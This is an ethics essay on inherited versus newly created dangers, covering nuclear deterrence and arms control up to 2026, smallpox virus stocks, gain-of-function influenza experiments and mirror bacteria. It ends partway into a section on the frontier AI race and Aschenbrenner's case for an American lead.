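In the United States, the National Conference of Catholic Bishops reached a similar position in May 1983, when it adopted the pastoral letter *The Challenge of Peace* by a vote of 238 to 9, according to Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say “No” to Nuclear Arms*. In the letter, the bishops ruled out attacks on cities, even in retaliation, and said they could not imagine a situation that would justify starting a nuclear war. Officials had assured them that the United States did not target civilians as such. The bishops replied that the American war plan listed 60 "military" targets inside Moscow alone, so the number of deaths would be much the same.

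Even so, the bishops did not ask the United States to disarm on its own. Pope John Paul II had told the United Nations in 1982 that deterrence could still be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament, though not as an end in itself. The bishops concluded from this that they had to protect both the world from nuclear war and the independence of nations, including small ones that a stronger neighbour might threaten. They gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance" on three conditions. Its only purpose could be to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, which ruled out plans to fight and win a long nuclear war. The government had to settle for a force large enough to deter and give up seeking superiority. It also had to judge every new weapon or change of doctrine by whether it made disarmament more or less likely.

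Applying these criteria, the bishops opposed missiles that were easy to destroy on the ground but could quickly destroy the other side's missiles, because such weapons seem useful mainly for striking first. They also proposed a way to disarm that required little trust in the Soviet Union. The United States would take a limited step for a fixed period and drop it if the Soviets did not respond. Their model was President Kennedy's 1963 announcement that he would forgo further nuclear tests, which led within months to a partial test ban.

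It is obviously hard to justify threatening to do something that one believes one should almost certainly never do. The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in 1978 that it may be right to form an intention that would be wrong to carry out, if forming it prevents the situation in which one would have to carry it out. But a government can't deter anyone with a private intention. It has to build missiles and train crews to fire them, and a mistake can then lead to a launch whatever anybody intended. Nye sees a similar problem, that deterrence needs some prospect of the weapons being used, while every increase in that prospect makes a disaster more likely. He thinks a small prospect is enough, and that the existence of the weapons provides most of it.

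Nye's book gives five maxims for what he calls just deterrence. Self-defence is a just but limited cause that does not extend to ideological crusades. Governments should never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons, should minimise harm to innocent people, should reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term, and should rely less on the weapons over time. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist and former student of Nye's, later proposed stricter rules for American policy, including never using a nuclear weapon on a target that a conventional one could destroy.

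The bishops' conditions are harder to evade than Nye's maxims. A government can fail the bishops' test over a single missile, whereas Nye asks it to reduce its reliance on nuclear weapons whenever it can do so "without unacceptably increasing current risks", and officials can always argue that the time is wrong. For example, Nye himself would like the United States to promise never to use nuclear weapons first and thinks it should have done so in the 1990s, but he considers the present too tense.

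Nye also deals with an old objection a little too quickly. The theologian Paul Ramsey compared deterrence to tying babies to the bumpers of cars so that people drive more carefully. Nye answers that citizens today don't suffer the anxiety that the babies would. But most babies would not understand the danger either. The practice seems wrong because other people have put the babies in danger with no way to escape, though the benefit may well be real. People in countries without nuclear weapons are in roughly this position. That gives nuclear states a reason to stop endangering them as soon as they safely can, which Nye's fifth maxim also implies.

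### The Holy See withdraws its acceptance

Before the 1983 letter, the American bishops said that if hope of negotiation disappeared, the Church would almost certainly have to condemn possession of nuclear weapons as well as their use, according to Crisis Magazine's *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order*. By late 1985 they saw growing evidence that governments were not meeting the conditions for tolerating possession. The Berkley Center's *Clear Moral Guidance Toward Nuclear Abolition* reports that in 1998, 75 of the bishops concluded that the United States had failed the test of progress towards disarmament and condemned its deterrence policy.

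The Vatican came to the same view more slowly. In 2013 its delegation told the UN General Assembly that the time for accepting deterrence was long past, because the doctrine was driving the development of ever newer weapons (reprinted in USCCB, 2015). A year later Tomasi (2014), in *Statement by the Holy See at the Vienna Conference*, described the steps taken so far as "limited, insufficient, and frozen in space and time". In 2017 Pope Francis said in *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the International Symposium* that the world should firmly condemn both the threat of using nuclear weapons and "their very possession". Pope Leo XIV has kept this position. In July 2026, The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges nuclear disarmament in new book* reported his view that true peace comes through disarmament, not deterrence.

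The main change was in the Vatican's reading of the facts. The Arms Control Association's *Papal Condemnation of Nuclear Deterrence and What Is Next* explains that the Vatican's earlier acceptance of deterrence had always depended on circumstances, and that the Vatican judged the nuclear powers had not made full use of the end of the Cold War. The Association also reported further reasons from Tomasi, the Vatican's envoy in Geneva. He thought deterrence was less stabilising in a world of several rival powers, and that the danger of accident or theft was too high. He also asked why some states should need nuclear weapons for their security when all the others have to manage without them.

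That last question is a good one, and the nuclear-armed states have never really answered it. The complaint that progress had frozen was more debatable. As the Jesuit magazine America noted at the time, American and Russian negotiators had brought the stockpiles down substantially, and by 2014 most of the warheads of the 1980s were gone. But no nuclear-armed government was planning for a time when it would have none, and all of them were renewing the weapons they had left. The bishops' conditions required more of these governments than reducing their stockpiles.

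Those who condemn possession can still allow owners time to disarm. Someone who discovers old, unstable explosives in his cellar shouldn't keep them, but he may hold them for as long as it takes to get rid of them safely. Pope Francis likewise spoke of a process of dismantling. In 1983, the bishops let a government keep its arsenal to deter others, provided that it worked towards disarmament. On the later view, only the needs of safe disposal can justify a delay.

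### The legal bargain

Governments had made their own conditional arrangement in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

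In return, Article VI commits every member, including the five, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. The treaty recognises that the five have nuclear weapons and sets no deadline for giving them up, but it doesn't state that they may keep them permanently. Some American officials have concluded that Article VI requires only an honest attempt to negotiate. The American bishops thought the superpowers had not made even that attempt, and wrote in 1983 that they had not kept their promise.

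The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and the Court gave its opinion in 1996. Lijon Eknilang, who was a child on Rongelap when ash from the Bravo test fell there, was among those who gave evidence. The Court found that threat or use would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether either would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this finding, and the president's casting vote carried it.

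The judges were less evenly divided over nuclear weapons than the tie suggests. Three of the seven who voted against objected to the exception because they thought use was unlawful in every case. Ten of the fourteen therefore held that use was at least generally unlawful. The Court declined to rule on the policy of deterrence, so it neither condemned nor approved possession. The judges held unanimously that states have a duty to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and to "bring to a conclusion" those negotiations. The second part of that duty goes further than the words of Article VI.

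An opinion of this kind does not bind anyone, which is partly why the Marshall Islands sued the nine nuclear-armed states in 2014. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, and none of the other six agreed to appear. In October 2016 the Court dismissed the three remaining cases without considering whether the defendants had negotiated in good faith. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed, because the defendants could not have known that it opposed their conduct specifically. The Court found that the Marshall Islands' criticism at a disarmament conference earlier in 2014 had been too general to create a dispute. The vote was nine to seven in the cases against India and Pakistan, and eight to eight in the case against Britain, where the president again cast the deciding vote. Several dissenters found the decision excessively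 formal, since the two sides had been disagreeing before the Court for two years. No international court has yet ruled on whether a nuclear-armed state has broken its duty to negotiate.

### Responsible owners and the treaty to ban the weapons

The nuclear-armed states usually describe themselves as responsible. Britain and India both use that word about their own arsenals, and the United States calls its programme for maintaining warheads without test explosions "stockpile stewardship". In January 2022 the five recognised nuclear powers jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and that their weapons should serve to defend, deter aggression and prevent war. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine and tried to keep other countries out of the war by hinting that it might use nuclear weapons.

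States with nuclear arsenals do exercise some real responsibility by using electronic locks, hotlines and guards, which make an accident or a theft less likely. The great powers have also not fought each other directly since the Korean War, which Nye credits partly to nuclear weapons, though the American bishops cautioned that the absence of nuclear war does not prove that deterrence prevented it. In any case, taking good care of a weapon is a reason to trust the owner with it until it is removed, but does little to settle how long the owner may delay removing it.

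In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use them. Its preamble counters the idea of stewardship with the statement that "all States share the responsibility to prevent any use of nuclear weapons". On that view, countries without nuclear weapons have as much right as those with them to decide what should happen to the weapons. The United States, Britain and France said the same day that they would never join, because the ban was incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which they said had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years.

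The ban treaty lets a nuclear-armed state join while it still has warheads. The state must take them off operational status at once and then destroy them on an agreed timetable, which the members have limited to ten years. These terms make the treaty less reckless about withdrawing weapons than its critics suggest. But it cannot make two rivals disarm together, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. Consensus is easier to reach without them, since no member has warheads to dismantle. Perera (2026), in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, reports that the members adopted nine decisions by consensus at the treaty's first review conference, held at the United Nations.

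### Arsenals in 2026

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes the standard estimates of nuclear forces. Its *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 2,400 are retired and awaiting dismantlement, and the rest are in military stockpiles. More than 2,000 are on ballistic missiles kept on high alert. The figures below, from SIPRI (2026), exclude retired warheads.

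| State | Stockpile, January 2025 | Stockpile, January 2026 | Deployed, January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 600 | 620 | 34 |
| France | 290 | 290 | 280 |
| Britain | 225 | 225 | 120 |
| India | 180 | 190 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | 0 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 9,614 | 9,745 | 4,012 |

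The usable stockpile grew by about 130 warheads in a year. That may overstate the change, since most of the increase is Russian and part of it reflects new information that led SIPRI to revise its estimate, but the direction is clear. Kristensen and Korda (2026) explain in *World nuclear forces* that the world total is falling only because Russia and the United States are still dismantling retired warheads. Dismantling is slowing, and new warheads may soon outnumber those scrapped. China is expanding its arsenal fastest. Britain has raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 to 260 warheads, and in March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in France's stockpile.

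New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and required them to exchange data, so outsiders have also lost a source of information about these forces.

Three months later the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty held their five-yearly review and failed to agree on a final document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that a major obstacle was a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. American delegates insisted on keeping the sentence, but Iran rejected it and wanted the text to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the draft forward and called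 a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) points out that all three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, so this collapse should not be read as a judgement on Article VI. What the five nuclear-weapon states are doing with their arsenals is stronger evidence against them. Garwin's reassuring figure of 5 per cent required the danger to shrink by a fifth every year, and few people, if any, think it shrank at all in 2025.

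### When a replacement becomes a new danger

Missiles and warheads age, so even a state that only wants to keep its existing arsenal must repair and replace equipment. Governments call nearly everything they do to their arsenals "modernisation", though Kristensen and Korda observe that the work goes well beyond maintenance. Maintenance covers whatever a government needs to do to keep its existing weapons safe and working until it can remove them, and any danger beyond what that involves is a new risk.

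The American Sentinel missile is a good test case because it looks like a simple replacement. The United States keeps about 400 Minuteman III missiles in underground silos, each with one warhead, and plans to replace them with Sentinels. If the Air Force changes nothing else, Russia and China will face roughly the same threat as before.

The first doubt is whether the Minuteman missile needs a replacement. The Air Force planned to retire it in the mid-2030s, but its successor, the Sentinel, is now at least four years late and about 81 per cent over budget, so the Minuteman will stay in service until at least 2050. Kristensen and Korda add that officials dismissed apparently workable and far cheaper alternatives before they approved the Sentinel. If the Minuteman can last another quarter of a century, the government had time to find out whether it needed a new missile.

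A second doubt is about how long the danger lasts. The Minuteman's danger would have ended when the missile wore out, but the Air Force wants its replacement, the Sentinel, to serve into the 2070s. Although officials in 2060 will have inherited the Sentinel, the people who ordered it did not inherit it. Replacing a weapon that would have worn out is a choice to prolong the danger, and that choice requires its own justification.

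Keeping missiles in silos is also particularly risky. An enemy knows exactly where they are, so a president who receives warning of an attack may have only minutes to decide whether to fire them before they are destroyed. The warning can be false. In 1979 someone at the American warning centre loaded a training exercise into the live system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip produced false warnings of Soviet missiles. Submarines don't force this choice, because an enemy can't find them, and Nye thinks the oceans are still opaque enough to hide them. William Perry, a former secretary of defence, has argued for scrapping the silo missiles. Their defenders reply that an attacker would need hundreds of warheads to destroy so many silos, and that nobody would start an attack on that scale lightly. That is a serious argument for having missiles in silos, but the existing Minuteman missiles already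 meet that need.

Even so, the Sentinel mostly prolongs an old danger rather than creating a new one as the first hydrogen bomb did. It would create a new one, without any change to the missile itself, if the Air Force used the end of New START to put several warheads on each silo missile. Russia and China would have more reason to fear a disarming strike, and one of their warheads could destroy several American ones, so both sides would be readier to shoot first in a crisis. In 1983 the bishops singled out this kind of weapon, which is vulnerable to attack and able to destroy the other side's weapons.

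### Whether the permission covers expansion

The reasons for letting a state keep its arsenal are that the weapons already exist and that giving them up suddenly could make things worse. Those reasons support keeping, guarding and repairing the weapons, and reducing them as fast as safety allows. They don't support adding more, because giving up an unbuilt warhead can't be dangerous. Someone who accepts the constraint claim can therefore condemn an expansion without condemning every official who has to look after an existing stockpile.

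The best case for an exception is a small arsenal that an enemy could destroy in a single attack. The bishops allowed a force sufficient to deter, and a force that would not survive an attack may not be sufficient. China could argue this, since it has a sixth as many warheads as the United States, which is also planning a missile-defence system, Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion. Kristensen and Korda think that China's recent deployments are probably meant to strengthen its ability to strike back. But such a state should first try to hide, move or harden the warheads it has, which makes them safer from attack without adding to the number that could go off.

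The United States and Russia cannot plausibly use this excuse, since they own 83 per cent of the usable warheads between them. American advocates of a larger force cite China's growth. But SIPRI calculates that even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as either the United States or Russia has now. The case for expanding in response depends on a guess about what a rival will do later, as the case for the hydrogen bomb did, and already having thousands of warheads does not make that guess more reliable. Other countries are also losing the means to check such claims. Britain has stopped publishing the size of its arsenal, and France announced in March that it would do the same.

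## Smallpox stocks and engineered pathogens

The United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear warheads, also hold the only two authorised stocks of the smallpox virus. Smallpox killed about 30 per cent of the people who caught it, and perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century alone. Nobody has caught it naturally since October 1977. The stocks, like the warheads, are an inherited danger, but experiments that make other viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease than they do in nature create a new one. Defenders of the stocks and defenders of the experiments both say the world has to prepare for epidemics.

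### Keeping or destroying the last smallpox virus

The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980, but laboratories still had the virus. The last person to die of the disease was Janet Parker, a medical photographer who fell ill in 1978 in Birmingham, England, where she worked above a smallpox laboratory. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* counts 75 laboratories that held the virus in 1975 and two in 1984, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow. The Moscow stock is now at Vector, a state research centre in Siberia.

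The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, has tried several times to have both stocks destroyed. In 1996, on an expert committee's advice, it set a date of 30 June 1999. Neither country had destroyed its stock by then, and the Assembly let them keep the virus for more research. In 2007 it asked for a major review so that it could agree on a new date in 2011, but it put the decision off again that year, as *Smallpox Still Haunts Scientists* recounts. It also failed to set a date in 2014.

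Weinstein (2011), in *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, gives two main reasons to keep the stocks. The virus is remarkably good at altering the human immune response, and scientists may need the intact virus to learn how. Destroying the stocks also wouldn't guarantee that smallpox was gone for good, because laboratories can now recreate the virus and nature might produce it again. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* accepts that somebody could rebuild the virus but recommends destroying the stocks anyway, because researchers have largely completed the work that WHO approved. It also argues that with no official stocks left, everyone would know that a new case came from a deliberate act, and that while the United States and Russia keep the virus, hostile governments can cite them as an excuse for their own biological weapons.

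The possibility of rebuilding the virus only partly supports Weinstein's case. Destroying the stocks would not remove the danger entirely, but it would also be reversible, so nobody needs to keep live virus in case a use for it turns up. A WHO committee had already pointed out in 1986 that scientists could preserve the genes for study without live virus. The better argument for keeping the stocks was that new medicines needed testing against it. According to *Modulating Vaccinia Virus Immunomodulators to Improve Immunological Memory*, WHO limited the research to diagnostic tests, antiviral drugs and a safer vaccine for people who couldn't tolerate the old one. These are real benefits, and doctors used one of the newer smallpox vaccines against mpox in 2022, but each finished product removes a reason for keeping the virus.

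Outsiders have more say over these stocks than over any nuclear arsenal. A WHO committee has reviewed the research annually since 1999, and WHO also inspects both laboratories. Giving up the virus would also be safer than giving up warheads, because countries protect themselves from a smallpox attack with vaccine, which manufacturers make from a different and much milder virus. The states that hold smallpox therefore have a weaker excuse for delaying than the nuclear-armed states.

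Destroying the official stocks would not eliminate any hidden ones. In 2014 American government scientists found forgotten vials from the 1950s in a storeroom in Bethesda, Maryland, and some of the virus in them was still alive. The possibility of hidden stocks is a good reason to keep plenty of vaccine, but only a modest one to keep the virus. The number of known places from which smallpox could escape has nevertheless fallen from 75 to two, while the number for engineered influenza viruses has risen from zero.

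### The influenza experiments

H5N1 bird flu has killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two laboratories made forms of it that spread through the air between ferrets, which most influenza research uses as a model for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led one team, and Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam led the other. Fouchier described the result as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Both teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a human pandemic, and which genetic changes health officials should watch for.

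The US government's advisory board on biosecurity asked both teams to leave out details that might help someone make a weapon. It later changed its mind, and journals published revised papers in full in 2012. In January of that year, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues had announced a 60-day pause in such work. The researchers who wanted to do the experiments also decided when it was safe to resume them. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* records that the pause lasted a year and that the researchers declared it over themselves, after three of them had said that some countries met the conditions for resuming.

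Accidents in American government laboratories revived the dispute. In October 2014 the Obama administration stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more easily spread among mammals through the air. It also asked scientists already funded for such work to stop voluntarily. Officials identified 18 projects that the pause might cover.

### Two estimates of the risk

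The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby supported the pause. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), they roughly estimated the risk that such research would cause a pandemic. American laboratories that handled dangerous agents had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, over 2,044 laboratory-years, or a chance of about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. In models of influenza outbreaks, an infected worker started an uncontrolled epidemic between 5 and 60 per cent of the time. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory does this work.

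To estimate deaths, they assumed that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38 per cent of the world's seven billion people, the same share as past influenza pandemics, and kill 1 to 60 per cent of those infected. They put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The article gives 2 million deaths for the smallest pandemic, which must be a slip, since 1 per cent of 24 per cent of seven billion is about 17 million. The expected toll of 2,000 is consistent with 17 million.

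Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, used the same accident reports and got a very different answer. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he put the rate at less than one per 70,000 person-years. He divided this by 10 because his staff work in pairs with sealed cabinets, by about three because they are vaccinated, and by five because they take antiviral drugs after any possible exposure. With ten people in the laboratory, that comes to less than one infection in a million years. He then cut the chance of further spread by a factor of 100 because vaccinated and treated people shed less virus, by another factor of 100 for quarantine, and by a factor of two because a virus adapted to ferrets should spread less well in humans.

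| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of an infected worker, per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | less than 1 in 1 million |
| Chance that the infection then spreads | 5 to 60 per cent | 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 33,000 |
| Chance of both, per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | less than 1 in 33 billion |

The estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million, the product of a roughly 2,000-fold difference in the chance of infection and a 20,000-fold difference in the chance of spread. Half of Fouchier's adjustments are round numbers he chose because nobody had measured the true values. In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called the factor of 10 for better equipment arbitrary and objected to the factor of 100 for quarantine on similar grounds. They thought vaccines and drugs would reduce an infected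 worker's infectiousness by a factor of five to eight, not 100. They also accused him of counting some protections twice, since many of the workers in the original accident reports had been vaccinated and treated.

Fouchier read too much into the absence of viral infections from the reports. Even with no such infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 2,044, or 0.15 per cent, which is nearly Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure. Viruses had infected laboratory workers in several other countries.

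A more serious problem is that Fouchier multiplied the effects of his safeguards together as if they were independent, when one mistake can defeat nearly all of them. In three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014, staff sent anthrax, Ebola or H5N1 material out of high containment because they wrongly thought it was harmless. Sealed cabinets can't contain material that staff send elsewhere, and nobody quarantines a colleague in another building who doesn't know about the exposure. Suppose such a mistake infects someone once in a million laboratory-years and the infection has a 5 per cent chance of spreading. The risk from this alone is 1 in 20 million per laboratory per year, more than a thousand times Fouchier's figure. As with the calculations about igniting the air, the main risk is a mistake that the calculation leaves out.

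Fouchier was right that his laboratory was probably much safer than the average one in the reports, and that nobody knows whether the ferret viruses would spread in people or how many they would kill. Lipsitch and Inglesby had listed most of these doubts themselves, along with reasons why their figures might be too low, such as weaker standards abroad. But given their range of deaths, even a laboratory 100 times safer than their lower figure would kill between 17 and 1,600 people a year on average. Only a large benefit that safer work can't provide could justify that.

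### Whether the experiments were necessary

Supporters such as the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and Michael Imperiale argued that only an experiment could prove H5N1 capable of spreading between mammals. Health officials used the results. When teams at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention saw some of the same mutations in viruses from Cambodia, they sent people there to investigate.

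Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the mutations were poor predictors, because the same change can have different effects in different strains. The strain that caused the 2009 influenza pandemic lacked one of the best-known warning signs. Several governments were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the ferret experiments, and Lipsitch and Inglesby found no effect of the results on later preparations. They thought the experiments' benefits should be compared with what the same money would achieve in safer research, better surveillance or vaccine development. In *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?*, Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017) still thought that the promised benefits had "yet to materialize".

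Fouchier's argument that the virus had adapted to ferrets also weakens the case for his research. If ferret viruses are a poor guide to human ones, the experiments are less dangerous but also less useful. Imperiale and Casadevall made the reverse argument, that critics who doubted the benefits should doubt the risks too. Both sides have a point, but the uncertainty reduces the benefits more than the risks. Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed that one in four such viruses would be dangerous to people. The research would then carry a quarter of the original risk, which is still very large, while three out of four of its warnings would lead officials to prepare for the wrong strain.

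The philosopher Michael Selgelid, whom the US National Institutes of Health asked for an ethical analysis, uses an invented example in *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) to show how much the case for such research depends on its benefits. He supposes a 10 per cent chance of a natural H5N1 pandemic that would kill 100 million people, which gives an average of 10 million deaths without the research. The research has a 50 per cent chance of finding measures that would reduce deaths in a natural pandemic to 40 million, but it adds small risks of an escape or an attack. With these risks included, the average falls to 9.66 million deaths, and the research seems worthwhile. If its chance of success against a natural pandemic were 40 per cent, the average would be 10.26 million, more than without the research. Even with a 50 per cent chance of success, the research brings a 0.06 per cent chance of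 killing 2.5 billion people with a virus that nature would not have produced.

Fouchier also replied to critics that natural influenza pandemics come about every 30 years, so the next one is far more likely to start in nature than in a laboratory. That is probably true, but it supports the experiments only if they help to stop a natural pandemic. He told a later critic that many of the safety objections "apply equally to natural pathogens" (Fouchier). If a virus is already infecting people everywhere, an escape from a laboratory adds little risk. But smallpox is a natural pathogen that no longer infects anyone, and governments accepted the objections in its case and reduced the number of laboratories holding it to two.

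### People in other countries

*The ethics of biosafety considerations in gain-of-function research* (Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson, 2015) argues that research that endangers the public should meet two conditions of the Nuremberg Code, the rules for experiments on people that American judges wrote in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors. The research must promise results for the good of society that no other method can provide, and its risk must be proportionate to the benefit. The Code also requires consent, which a laboratory can't get from everyone in the world.

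Evans has also argued, partly in this joint work, which Selgelid summarises, that people benefit from a discovery only if their country can detect outbreaks, make or buy vaccine and get it to clinics. Countries differ enormously in their ability to do this, but a virus that escaped from Rotterdam or Wisconsin could reach all of them. People in a poor country would therefore face the full danger, and probably suffer more because their hospitals are weaker, but could expect little of the benefit. In 2007 Indonesia, which had more human deaths from H5N1 than any other country, stopped sending virus samples to WHO because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford.

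This is a strong objection if risks are fair only when they benefit everyone exposed to them. Selgelid gives the best available reply, which is that this rule is too strict. Rich countries benefit more from nearly all science, so the rule would condemn most research that carries any risk abroad. He proposes treating fairness as a matter of degree. The more a government does to protect vulnerable people in other countries, share the results and compensate anyone harmed, the more acceptable its research becomes. A defender can add that natural pandemics also hit poor countries hard, so their people have a great deal to gain from preventing one.

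The reply is convincing as long as governments do these things first. WHO's members agreed in 2011 that vaccine makers who receive influenza samples should set aside some of their products for poorer countries. But in 2021 rich countries bought most of the early Covid-19 vaccine. Compensation is even less plausible, since no government could pay for a pandemic that killed 17 million people. Selgelid also thinks research is more acceptable when other countries accept it, but the governments that funded the ferret experiments did not ask for that acceptance.

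### From the funding pause to the 2025 order

The American pause ended in December 2017. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the Department of Health and Human Services began to review proposals for work on "enhanced" pathogens, those that research had made more transmissible or more virulent. The policy expressly excluded pathogens found in nature, however dangerous. It therefore matched the distinction between inherited and new dangers fairly closely, though it covered only research that the department funded.

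Covid-19 hardened opinions but did not settle the dispute. Imperiale and Casadevall (2020), in *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, thought the pandemic had supported some of each side's arguments. Many American politicians came to suspect that it had begun with a laboratory accident in Wuhan, a claim that nobody has proved or disproved. Scientists with differing views at a workshop of the American Academy of Microbiology stressed that pathogen research is necessary and that the contested experiments are a very small part of it (Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues, 2023, *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*).

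On 5 May 2025, a day before a broader review policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. It ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. It also suspended such funding at home until the White House wrote a new policy, due within 120 days. That summer the National Institutes of Health told dozens of researchers to suspend their projects. Some of these projects studied tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year. Many scientists complained that the order's definition was too vague. The White House missed its September deadline, and the suspensions continued without a new policy.

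The order takes the danger seriously, but a vague ban can stop work on existing diseases as well as the creation of new ones. A more precise rule was available in a report that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published in 2024: researchers should choose a safer study over one with an enhanced pathogen when it could bring the same benefits.

### The call not to make mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite form of each of these molecules.

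Scientists once thought that mirror bacteria might be especially safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recalls that *Regenesis*, a book by the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis, promoted the idea that mirror life would not interact with ordinary life and so could serve industry without catching or spreading infections. Later researchers saw that this isolation could also make mirror bacteria dangerous. If the immune system could not recognise them and natural predators could not eat them, they might multiply in people, animals and the soil with little to stop them.

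In December 2024, 38 scientists made the constraint claim about mirror life in *Science*, arguing that nobody should create it unless new evidence dispelled the concerns. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells. They could have used the replacement argument, since they expected that someone might create a mirror cell within 10 to 30 years and they were better qualified than most to do it carefully. Instead, they concluded that their knowledge obliged them to stop and to warn others while the work was still at an early stage.

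Abstaining was easier for these scientists than for most builders of dangerous technology. No mirror disease is known to exist in nature, so nobody needs mirror bacteria to prepare for one. The scientists also had no military rival, and most of the hoped-for benefits were distant. Much of the research on the danger doesn't require a mirror organism either. *Microbial Primer* points out that scientists can learn how mirror bacteria might fare in the wild by studying how ordinary bacteria cope with mirror-image nutrients.

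The reception has been mostly favourable. *Microbial Primer* agrees that researchers should avoid direct experiments, although many uncertainties remain. Supporters of the call set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to organise international meetings, and *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium in Tokyo where Japanese cell scientists discussed how to regulate the field. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*, which explores an optical test for detecting mirror life, notes that governments are considering the hazards too. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* is more mixed. It observes that most discussion has been about the dangers and argues that people should consider the opportunities as well.

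Deciding where to stop this research is still difficult. Mirror-image proteins can't reproduce, and they may make good drugs because the body is slow to break them down. Laboratories are already making mirror enzymes and other parts for such purposes, but each new part also brings them a little closer to building a complete mirror cell.

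## The race to transformative AI

Unlike the scientists who gave up mirror bacteria, the companies and governments behind frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, usually think they have a military rival to worry about. Several of the companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as the best humans, and then superintelligence, which would do it far better. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but all three companies have kept developing frontier AI.

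### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American race in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that AI would soon take over AI research and then compress decades of military progress into a few years. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years in the 1991 Gulf War, when it destroyed a large Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours. He thought such a lead might even defeat a nuclear deterrent, because swarms of small drones and better sensors could find submarines and missile launchers.

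Aschenbrenner also wanted the lead for safety. A country two months ahead of its rival would have to rush, but a country two years ahead could "cash in" part of the lead, for example by stopping for six months to make sure it could control its systems. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits on the technology.

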